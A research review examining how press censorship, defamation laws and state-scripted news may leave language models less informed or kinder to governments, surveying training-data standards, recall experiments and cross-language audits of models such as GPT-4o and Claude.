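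Two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 contain more detail. One, GB/T 45654-2025, sets safety requirements for generative AI services. An earlier draft, translated in ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, required developers to assess each source before collecting from it. Developers could not use a source if more than 5% of its information was "illegal and unhealthy". Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes guidance on AI compliance, lists the same threshold in the final version.

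The other standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), from China's market regulator, SAMR, covers how developers collect, process and use training data. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a draft under the title *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. They note that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that portrays China unflatteringly.

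A rule that excludes any source with more than 5% forbidden content can remove far more than the forbidden text. Suppose 600 of an exile news site's 10,000 articles break Chinese rules. That is 6%, so a developer who followed the rule would also lose the other 9,400, including reports on exam results and house prices. Copies on foreign servers can preserve deleted articles for others, but they would be of little use to this developer.

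It is unclear how strictly companies follow the standards. Both are officially recommendations. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, its translation of the final safety requirements, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. But a company that needs the regulator's approval has a good reason to follow the regulator's recommendations. American developers don't have to follow these rules for the models they offer outside China, so the rules can't explain the state-scripted phrases in GPT-4o or Claude.

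### Why missing criticism is harder to count

Waight and colleagues could count state-coordinated text because they had the scripts to compare it with. Articles that journalists were too frightened to write can't be counted this way, because nobody has a collection of them. Pan and Xu say that decades of censorship have left information about events such as protests largely absent from Chinese training corpora. That fits the high deletion rates that King and colleagues found, but Pan and Xu didn't search a corpus to measure what was missing. Such a search would work only for events recorded elsewhere.

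Even some crawler bans can't be detected from a corpus. Lawenda found that lists of websites taken from Common Crawl missed about a third of the Slovak sites that opted out of AI training, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler are left off the lists. Slovakia's domain registry publishes all 493,505 of its domains, so Lawenda could draw a random sample and find sites the lists had missed.

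Missing criticism also raises the measured share of state text, because that share depends on how much other text is in the corpus. Suppose that 24 of the 100 documents that mention a certain leader match state scripts. If fear and censorship kept another 100 independent documents off the web, the share would have been 12% in a free country. The corpus would look the same if they had kept none off and the 24% reflected only how much the state published.

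## What does scarce or one-sided text do to a model?

A model is less likely to recall a fact that few documents state. Its descriptions of a subject also tend to lean the same way as the documents it was trained on. Experiments support both effects, but nobody seems to have compared models trained with and without the reporting that a censor removed, so we can only infer the effect of missing criticism from experiments on other kinds of text.

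The two effects can occur separately. One model could describe a provincial court neutrally but be unable to name the judge whom a newspaper accused of taking bribes. Another could know about the accusation and still describe the court much as the government does.

### Fewer documents, weaker recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

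People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about obscure subjects, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of a training corpus, and training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had only ever had a few, both models did about equally badly.

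This suggests that censorship does the most damage to a model's knowledge when it removes a story that many outlets would have carried. If only one local newspaper would have reported a bribe, the model might not have learned about it even without censorship.

Newer models store much more, but they still have trouble recalling rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. They then asked ordinary questions about the same fact, in different wordings and from both directions. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

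| | Most-read fifth of pages | Least-read fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning first | 95.9% | 83.4% |

A model may therefore have stored a little-known scandal and still fail to mention it when a user asks a plain question. Recall also depends on which party the question names. If an article says that a contractor paid a minister, a model may answer "Whom did the contractor pay?" more reliably than "Who paid the minister?", although users are more likely to ask about the minister.

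All of these facts were on Wikipedia, though, which developers are likely to include in their training data. An allegation that appeared once in a local newspaper is probably much rarer than anything in this test.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated how far a larger model can make up for scarce text. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

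quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If a topic has a tenth as many works, the second term falls by 0.46, and a model would need to be about twice as large to make up for it. If the same equation held for news, a law that cut writing about a ministry by nine-tenths would reduce recall about as much as halving the size of the model.

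The study's evidence is limited because it covers only English-language academic references, its two variables explain only 60% of the variation in quality, and Smith and colleagues did not experimentally vary the amount of text. Still, the gap between common and rare topics is large even in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a common topic, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a rare one. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic.

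A model with poor recall can still produce just as much text. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, gave nine references on political science, but eight were the same 1971 book with different publication years.

### Can a model catch up later?

Ignorance that comes from missing text seems to last. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a scientific subject out of a corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models learned little about the subject even when they were then trained on up to 300 million tokens about it. Other researchers had used later training to suppress knowledge that models already had, but a few hundred steps of further training usually restored it. In the filtered models, the ignorance lasted for up to 10,000 steps.

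Adding a few recovered newspaper articles at the end of training may not undo the effect of leaving them out earlier. However, models trained on filtered text could use the missing facts when someone put them in the prompt, so a model that can't recall an article may still answer well if the prompt includes it.

Censorship may never leave a model as ignorant as the filtering in this experiment did. The stricter filter removed more than 8% of all documents. A censored corpus usually still contains plenty of other text about the ministry, which would probably help a model learn about the missing scandal later. The extra training was also less than a thousandth of the original, so the experiment doesn't show that the ignorance is permanent.

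### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) examines the effect of one-sided text by comparing software trained on Baidu Baike with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, and on sensitive pages, such as those about national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. Wikipedia publishes edits immediately, but China has blocked the Chinese-language version since 2015.

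Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, an older technology than today's language models. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300 of them, based on the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get lists that point in similar directions. For each political word t, they calculated

s = average cos(t, positive words) − average cos(t, negative words)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two lists. They did this with two sets of positive and negative words. One reflected the themes of Chinese propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity against words for chaos and decline. The other was a general list of words of praise and criticism. The table gives the difference between the encyclopaedias in standard deviations, and a positive number means that Baidu Baike was kinder.

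| Subject | Stability against chaos | Praise against criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Protest and other collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Baidu Baike linked the Party with much more positive words than Wikipedia did, and linked democracy with more negative ones. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The figures of 0.06 and −0.09 could easily be due to chance.

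In the last row, Baidu Baike seems more favorable to dissidents on one list but less favorable on the other. Yang and Roberts think it probably contained too little about them for the software to form clear associations. Baidu Baike was about 16 times larger than Chinese-language Wikipedia, but for two-thirds of the 18 people in this group, Wikipedia had more pages linking to their names. Censorship can therefore leave a model with few clear associations for a dissident, even if the government would prefer negative ones.

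These differences affected software that Yang and Roberts built from each set of embeddings to label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained both versions on the same labelled examples. The two versions were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed. For example, one headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. People and the Wikipedia-based version labelled it positive, but the version based on Baidu Baike labelled it negative.

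Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopaedias, such as who chooses to edit them. Wikipedia also doesn't fully show what people would write without censorship. Research they cite found that an earlier block in 2005 led even editors outside mainland China to contribute less, because they had lost many of their readers.

### Training a model on scripted news

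Waight and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of government text, because they chose what a language model read. They used Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model from Meta that anyone can download, whose original training included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining in three separate versions, each on different Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, which they matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
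- general web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without pages that resembled state-coordinated media.

Waight and colleagues saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They gave every copy the same short training in answering questions, mostly in English, then asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of the base model, which had the same question-answering training but no extra Chinese text.

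After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer that GPT-4o judged more favourable to China almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. Training on the other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted articles increased it.

After 64,000 documents, the models gave these answers in Chinese to the question "Is China an autocracy?":

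| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power |
| General web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

Individual answers did not always fit this pattern. When asked whether China's local elections were fair, all four models answered that they were at least somewhat fair. Only the model trained on unscripted state news mentioned that candidates need government approval, and the one trained on general web pages wrongly described a multi-party system. The results across all 144 questions are better evidence than any single answer.

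The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favorable to China, not by how much, so slight changes in most answers could produce it. But when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, the share that reflected well on China also rose most after training on scripted news.

Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also made answers more favorable in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Waight and colleagues link this to the number of tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. Articles a government wrote for readers in Beijing could therefore affect what a model tells someone in Taipei or Tokyo.

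Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusions, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But both models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a given number of articles. Llama 2's training data contained so little Chinese that there were few other Chinese texts to offset the scripted news. The articles also came near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence. The effect was weaker when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, and developers of commercial chatbots may well include Chinese examples.

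The experiment used a tiny amount of official text compared with the roughly 3.1 million matching documents in CulturaX. It also included no model trained on independent journalism. Comparing scripted with unscripted news shows the effect of direct scripting, but both came from state-controlled newspapers, so the gap between official and independent reporting could be larger.

Waight and colleagues' result is good evidence about propaganda, but its biggest limitation for studying speech-restrictive laws is that they only added text and never withheld any. When a court orders a newspaper to delete an article, or a law frightens a writer into silence, the loss of one side may tilt the model in the same direction as propaganda would, or it may just leave the model knowing less.

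### What English text can fill in

If a story is missing in one language, a model may still learn it from another. A user who asks about a Turkish minister in English can get an answer based on English-language reporting. If the user asks in Turkish, the model has to connect the question with what it learned in English. Names that look the same in both languages should help. Waight and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models trained mostly on English process other languages partly through English.

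In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer by withholding text. They continued training a small English-language model on Persian web pages. In the strictest version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 facts, such as the city where a famous person died. They then checked whether the model could, in Persian, pick the right answer from five plausible ones.

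Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not carry over. Facts about people and things from the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in English text, transferred at a rate close to guessing. Facts about the few such subjects that appeared often in English transferred moderately well. Oji and colleagues conclude that facts transfer only when their subject appears often in English text, and that even this may not be enough.

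English text is therefore most likely to fill gaps about a country's president or highest court, which foreign correspondents cover heavily. It is less likely to help with a provincial prosecutor, especially when the user asks in the local language, as most people who deal with that prosecutor would.

The model in this experiment had only 572 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and larger models may transfer more knowledge between languages. Persian also uses a different script from English, which makes transfer harder than for Turkish or Indonesian. But *Skill Issue* (2026) cites several studies in which models could not retrieve in one language what they had learned in another. It also notes that a model that gives the same answer in two languages has often stored the fact twice. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence that English text would make up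 for a deletion.

Oji and colleagues also found that facts are hard to delete completely. When they removed only the Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, the remaining text held clues to the fact. A censor who deletes the main report of a minister's arrest but misses later articles about his replacement may leave enough for a model to infer part of what happened.

### The missing experiment

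A direct test would train two models from scratch on the same corpus, except that one copy would have the suppressed reporting replaced with unrelated text of the same length. Kandpal and colleagues and Oji and colleagues came close to this, but they deleted text about ordinary facts that no government had tried to hide. They also tested only the models' factual recall, not their assessments of institutions.

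The test would need questions about the events in the missing articles and questions about the institution in general, such as whether its courts are independent. If the model trained on the censored corpus did worse only on the questions about events, that would suggest suppression mainly causes ignorance. If its general answers were also more favorable to the institution, missing text alone could bias a model. A third model, trained on the censored corpus plus official articles, would show how much propaganda adds.

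Some of the material already exists. King and colleagues copied Chinese posts before censors deleted them, and volunteers saved part of *Apple Daily*. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, could supply the official text.

Researchers could imitate self-censorship by taking news articles from a country with a free press and deleting those that a harsh defamation law would probably have prevented. They would have to guess which articles to delete, but they would know exactly which ones they had removed.

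Training many small language models from scratch on different mixes of text should be feasible, since O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Waight and colleagues say this kind of experiment is prohibitively expensive, which is probably true for the largest models.

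## Do models describe institutions more kindly where speech is restricted?

When a country has little press freedom, language models usually describe its government more kindly in the country's own language than in English. Researchers have found this pattern for China and, on average, across 37 other countries. Control of the press is a plausible cause, but these countries and languages differ in many other ways. No study has separated the effect of defamation or insult laws from other possible causes. There is very little evidence about powerful institutions other than governments.

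### Questions about China

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a set of 70 questions about China, such as whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, whether the National People's Congress was a "rubber stamp" and whether the Supreme People's Court was corrupt. They registered the design in advance, so they could not keep only the questions that gave striking results. Nine assistants picked the Chinese-language answer as more positive 75.3% of the time. The assistants were fluent in Chinese and had either studied Chinese politics or grown up in China, but they had no written rules for making this judgment.

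Another 191 questions concerned other countries and their leaders. On average, the assistants' choices were close to chance, but on individual questions most assistants often preferred the same answer, sometimes the Chinese-language one and sometimes the English one. The language of a question may therefore affect answers about other countries too, in directions that cancel out.

Waight and colleagues then tested four models on 828 questions about six countries, with a language model as the judge. The judge compared each pair of answers twice, once with both in Chinese and once with both in English. For questions about China, it picked the answer to the Chinese-language question this often:

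| Model | Chinese-language answer judged kinder to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus, a larger model | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o, a newer and more capable model | 84.0% |

A judge of this kind may have its own biases, so three research assistants labelled a sample of the pairs. Waight and colleagues used those labels to correct the estimates, and the results barely changed.

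Several models also described Russia and North Korea more kindly in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States and Britain. Patriotism among Chinese writers could explain kinder answers about China, but it is a weaker explanation for those about North Korea. Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments, so press control fits the result somewhat better than patriotism does. Still, people in China may think better of Russia than people who write in English do.

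A reviewer for the journal objected that none of this was surprising, since a model imitates its training text and everyone knows that the Chinese government controls the country's press. Waight and colleagues replied that the outcome was not obvious in advance. A model uses many of the same weights for every language, and post-training in one language can change its behaviour in others, so either could have evened out the differences. In the models they audited, neither did so completely.

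The result was the same with real users' questions. Waight and colleagues took 822 Chinese-language prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who shared their chats in return for free use of a chatbot. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models gave kinder answers in Chinese than in English. However, WildChat's volunteers may not be typical users, and people wrote the other 130 questions for human readers.

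Waight and colleagues estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. They read 98 of these conversations. Users asked the chatbot to write something in 46 of them, often for school or work, and asked for information or an opinion in only 29. A slant in an essay or a work report can reach people who never used the chatbot and don't know that it wrote the text.

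### Thirty-seven countries

If press control causes the gap, it should also appear in other countries with controlled media. This is hard to test in languages that many countries share. A model's Spanish answer about Cuba, for example, could draw on newspapers from Madrid and Mexico City, which the Cuban government doesn't control.

Waight and colleagues therefore chose countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live. Most Vietnamese text about Vietnam's government probably comes from people living under that government. They also dropped languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. That left 37 countries, which they grouped by their scores on the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index for 2022 and 2023:

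| Press freedom | Countries |
|---|---|
| Good | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
| Problematic | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| Difficult | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

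The rule keeps other countries' newspapers out of the comparison, but it also excludes some of the places where speech laws matter most. The list omits Russia, Iran, Cambodia and every Arabic-speaking country.

The audit put 4,941 questions about these countries to the same four models, in English and in the local language. About 60% concerned institutions such as parliaments, courts, elections and central banks. The rest were about the country as a whole or about named politicians.

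The less press freedom a country had, the more often the judge picked the local-language answer as the kinder one. In the freest countries, the Claude models were about equally kind in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly harsher in the local language. Waight and colleagues suggest that newspapers competing for readers print more bad news. If so, a free press may also bias a model, but toward criticism.

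To test whether some languages just have a more polite style, Waight and colleagues asked models about the United States in each of the 37 languages, and the link with press freedom mostly disappeared. However, the models were somewhat kinder to China in the languages of less free countries, so the effect may extend beyond a country's own government.

Questions about politicians produced much smaller differences, especially for the Claude models. Waight and colleagues think this is because Claude avoids judging individuals. The choice of politicians may also have reduced the differences. The researchers asked GPT-4o to list three leading government figures and three leading opposition figures in each country, and used the top two from each list, so about half of these questions concerned the opposition. A controlled press would probably flatter the president and attack the president's rivals,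 so averaging over both groups could hide these effects.

The companies had essentially retired all four models by the time the study appeared in 2026, so the researchers ran it again on newer ones. They report in a Good Authority article that GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, showed the same pattern across the 37 countries and China. They say the findings also held for models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

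The rerun, *Cross-National Audit*, leaves out refused questions, as *Model Audit* does. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. If those were the most sensitive questions, its answers to the rest may be a poor guide to how it treats governments.

### What else could explain the pattern

The 37-country result is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues say. They treat it as one part of a larger case, which includes their experiment showing that scripted news can shift a model's answers. That experiment used only Chinese text, so the claim that the same thing happened with Turkish or Hindi is an inference.

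The number of questions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Press freedom varies by country, not by question, so for this purpose there are 37 observations rather than 4,941. Only ten countries are in the two lowest groups, and four of those are in Central Asia and share a Soviet past. Waight and colleagues did account for the correlation between answers about the same country, and the differences between the groups remained.

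The gap could also come from the English answers, which may be unusually harsh because foreign reporting on a country such as Turkmenistan focuses on its problems. Waight and colleagues repeated part of the audit with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, and got similar results except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. The cause is therefore less likely to be something peculiar to English, but Spanish-language newspapers may cover Turkmenistan much as English-language ones do.

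India and Pakistan pose a different problem because both have large English-language presses. A model's English answers about India draw partly on newspapers that work under the same laws as the Hindi ones. The comparison could therefore understate the effect of those laws.

A model that lacks information can also seem to describe an institution kindly. Suppose someone asks in Turkmen whether Turkmenistan's courts are fair, and a model that has read very little Turkmen writes that the courts follow the constitution. In English, the same model mentions political trials. The judge rating the answers would call the Turkmen one kinder, although it may reflect a lack of information more than a good opinion of the courts.

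A shortage of text in a language can't easily explain the whole pattern. Estonian and Icelandic have few speakers but are spoken in countries with free presses, while Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers but are spoken in countries in the lowest group. A shortage of text may still explain the results for individual countries such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan.

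Translation adds more uncertainty for these smaller languages. GPT-4o translated all the questions and answers, and if it softened criticism when translating from Tajik, the Tajik answers would seem kinder than they were. To test its translations, Waight and colleagues had it translate 108 questions into each language and back, then compared the results with the originals. This test would catch garbled translations but might miss changes in tone. The check against human labels covered only Chinese and English.

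A language's speakers may not represent the whole country either. In South Africa, Waight and colleagues asked their questions in Afrikaans, which only a minority of South Africans speak at home. Afrikaans text about the government may reflect that community's politics more than the country's press freedom.

### Press freedom is not defamation law

The audit also provides little evidence about which kind of restriction matters. The press freedom index combines scores for politics, law, the economy, society and journalists' safety with counts of abuses against journalists. A country can get a low score because gangs murder reporters, even if its defamation law is mild. And many countries with criminal defamation laws must have fairly free presses, since UNESCO counts 160 countries with such laws.

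Waight and colleagues also tried five other measures from V-Dem, a project in which experts rate countries' political systems. The one closest to law rates what the state may legally remove from the internet. Others cover how often the government blocks political content and how far it respects free expression. Nearly all of them gave similar results, probably because countries that restrict speech in one way tend to restrict it in others. The similar results support a general link with media control, but the overlap between measures makes it harder to tell whether a defamation law, a blocked website or a state broadcaster is responsible.

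The audit probably missed the people whom some of these laws protect most. Thailand's lèse-majesté law protects the royal family, but the audit's questions about politicians were about members of the ruling and opposition parties. Researchers studying insult laws would need to ask models about the king and distinguish criticism a model never learned from criticism it refuses to repeat. The Oversight Board's refusal test suggests that such refusals could be common.

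Comparing places that share a language would help to isolate the effect of defamation law. Stanig found that newspapers covered corruption less in Mexican states with harsher defamation laws. A researcher could ask models in Spanish about those states' governments and check whether the answers are kinder or vaguer where the laws were harsher. The states also differ in wealth, crime and newspaper ownership, but much less than Sweden and Turkmenistan do.

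### One language in two scripts

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English is imperfect because translation always changes a question slightly. The Chinese word for "autocrat" may sound harsher or milder than the English one, and a model could respond to that difference. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by comparing two ways of writing Chinese.

People in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so a model receives different tokens and may associate them with different training text. Simplified text comes largely from places where Beijing controls what people publish online. Taiwan has no such controls, and Hong Kong has had fewer than the mainland.

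The researchers asked seven American models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to "tell me about" a long list of subjects. The sensitive subjects were 582 keywords that trigger censorship in China, 500 people whom China has detained for exercising their rights, and 65 subjects that the researchers chose. They gave each model each request ten times in each script.

In one example, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified characters about Tiananmen Square mentioned the 1989 student protests in passing. The answer in Traditional characters added that the authorities had used troops against the protesters and caused many casualties. Both answers mentioned the protests, so checking only for that would have shown no difference. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so most pairs probably differed less.

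For comparison, they also asked about 491 random nouns with no political meaning. If answers differ between the scripts for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as the amount of training text in each, the answers about these nouns should differ too.

They used four measures, counting a difference as evidence of censorship if it would rarely arise by chance. The last column below leaves out the models that also showed such a difference on the random nouns:

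| Measure | What counted as evidence | Models with a difference, out of 7 | Those without one on the nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A different rate in the two scripts | 6 | 5 |
| Sentiment | Less opinionated answers in Simplified | 4 | 2 |
| Censorship classifier | More "censored" answers in Simplified | 4 | 3 |
| Word associations | Fewer links to opinionated adjectives in Simplified | 3 | 1 |

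By their own rules, Ahmed and colleagues are right to conclude that every model showed some evidence of censorship, but the results are weaker than that suggests. The expected difference could have appeared 21 times across the last three measures, and it appeared 11 times, or 6 after excluding the models that also showed it on the nouns. The last column is only a rough guide, because there were fewer nouns than sensitive subjects, so a real difference on the nouns would have been harder to detect.

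The refusal results are even less clear. Ahmed and colleagues counted differences in either direction, and the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850). If censored text made models more reluctant to answer, we would expect more refusals in Simplified. Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which refused 4,392 times in Traditional and 2,665 times in Simplified. Without it, the totals are 5,443 in Traditional and 5,185 in Simplified. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. A developer's safety training could easily produce such uneven results.

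The researchers trained the censorship classifier, a smaller language model, on articles from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which they labelled uncensored, and Baidu Baike, which they labelled censored. It then identified the source of unfamiliar articles with 99.98% accuracy. That figure is suspiciously high, because most encyclopaedia articles cover subjects censors rarely touch, such as beetles and railway stations. The classifier must have relied largely on differences in style or layout.

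When tested on news, the classifier labelled 93% of articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored. The differences it detects are therefore not limited to encyclopaedias, but some of them may be differences in style between the two news sources. A harder test would use articles from a single newspaper before and after censorship became stricter.

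Style could also affect the comparison of scripts. The researchers converted all the Traditional answers to Simplified characters before analysing them, but this doesn't change the vocabulary, and people in Taiwan and on the mainland use different words for some everyday things, such as software. The classifier labelled almost none of the two Claude models' Simplified answers as censored, but a substantial number of their Traditional ones. Chinese censorship seems unlikely to have caused this difference.

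The sentiment scores are the most direct evidence on kindness. On subjects the researchers classed as pro-government, such as Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese. The same six models were more positive about the detained people in Traditional. Censorship would produce this pattern, which also agrees with the gap between Chinese and English.

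But we would expect the same result if people in Taiwan and on the mainland simply disagreed about the Communist Party. The random nouns can show whether the two groups write differently in general, but not whether they hold different political opinions. Political subjects that Chinese censors leave alone would have made a better comparison. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences could explain part of their results.

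The design could also understate the effect of censorship. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, training a model on scripted news in Simplified characters also made its answers in Traditional characters more favourable to China. If commercial models learn the same way, both sides of this comparison contain some slant, and subtracting one from the other removes part of the slant being measured.

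### Other languages, and questions of fact

At least one chatbot shows a similar pattern in Russian. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, Google's chatbot in particular followed Russia's known information controls more closely in Russian, and tended to give false information about opponents of Vladimir Putin. The chatbots differed a lot, which suggests that their shared training text was not the only cause.

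False statements about the opposition may do more harm than favourable descriptions of the president. Most of the audits can't detect false statements, because they measure how favourable an answer is, not whether it is accurate.

In *Political biases and inconsistencies in bilingual GPT models*, which Waight and colleagues cite, Zhou and Zhang (2024) came closer to testing knowledge. They asked GPT models the same questions about American and Chinese politics in English and Simplified Chinese. The models' knowledge and attitudes differed more between the languages on Chinese issues than on American ones. If two answers differ, at least one is incomplete or wrong, but finding out which still requires checking them.

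Waight and colleagues tested models on questions with checkable answers, though the subject, childhood vaccination, is far from censorship. They collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries for the age at which children should get a particular vaccine dose. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus for each recommended age, using the main language of the country concerned.

The models mostly gave the American age, even where a country's own recommendation differed (between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time). In those cases, GPT-4o gave the country's recommendation about 8% of the time if the country was home to 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time if it was home to 98%. A health ministry therefore seems to have more influence on a model's answers in a language that few other countries share.

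The test suggests that when local text is scarce, a model may fill the gap with facts from a country that its training data covers more, and a user could easily mistake them for local ones. But the questions didn't name a country, so an American answer to a question in Korean is not exactly an error about South Korea. The test also had nothing to do with press freedom, since governments want people to know their vaccine schedules.

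A direct test would be to ask models about documented events, such as convictions of ministers for bribery, in countries with different levels of press freedom. The list of events would need to come from a source that isn't subject to the laws of the country in question. The ministers compared would also need to be equally prominent, or a model might do worse on Tajikistan than on Denmark just because fewer people write about Tajikistan.

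### Courts, companies, police and religious bodies

Courts are the best covered of these institutions. In the 37-country audit, three of the twelve kinds of institution were the legal system, legal institutions and judicial institutions, with nearly 800 questions about qualities such as corruption, fairness and trustworthiness. Waight and colleagues report one result for all twelve kinds together, so a reader can't tell whether models describe courts more favorably than parliaments or central banks. Another researcher could probably work this out from their published data.

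None of these audits covered companies or police forces. Ahmed and colleagues included 20 religious subjects, such as Buddhism and Allah, but an answer about Buddhism reveals little about how a model treats a powerful monastery or church. Waight and colleagues expect their argument to apply to companies, interest groups and religious denominations that publish large amounts of consistent text. Apart from the vaccine test, however, they examined only governments, which they chose because governments have the most powerful media.

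Results for governments may not apply to companies. A government can censor its critics and also fill newspapers with its own text, while most companies can only sue, advertise and publish press releases. Many companies also operate in several countries and languages, so a newspaper abroad may print what a local one can't. But a medium-sized company attracts much less foreign coverage than a president does, so a few successful lawsuits could remove most of the criticism of it.

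Comparing languages also works poorly for the countries where companies are most likely to rely on libel law. Dent and Kenyon found that Australian newspapers made far fewer allegations about companies than American ones. But both countries publish in English, so comparing a model's answers across languages can't show whether it learned that difference.

Researchers could instead ask a model, in English, about pairs of Australian and American companies of similar size that regulators had fined for similar offences. If the model gave fewer correct details about the Australian fines, or described the Australian companies more kindly, libel law would be one possible reason. The size of the American press would be another, so the researchers would also need to ask about pairs of companies that had done nothing wrong, to compare how many correct details the model gives about each country's companies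 in general.

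## Is the cause missing text or developers' choices?

Most of the refusals researchers have recorded probably come from developers' choices, because models often decline to discuss things they know about. Missing or one-sided text may explain more of the slant in the answers models do give. The two causes are hard to separate completely because developers also choose what text to train on.

### Four reasons for a guarded answer

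Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the police closed a newspaper, and it replies only that the press must obey the law. There are at least four possible reasons:

| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Ignorance: the training text said little about the closure | Correct details almost never appear, however often someone asks and in whatever language |
| Slanted knowledge: the training text mostly gave the police's side | The model repeats that side confidently, even before post-training |
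| Trained refusal: the developer taught the model to avoid the subject | The model avoids it even on a user's own computer, but correct details sometimes slip out |
| Outside filter: separate software blocks the question or the answer | The block disappears when someone runs the model without that software |

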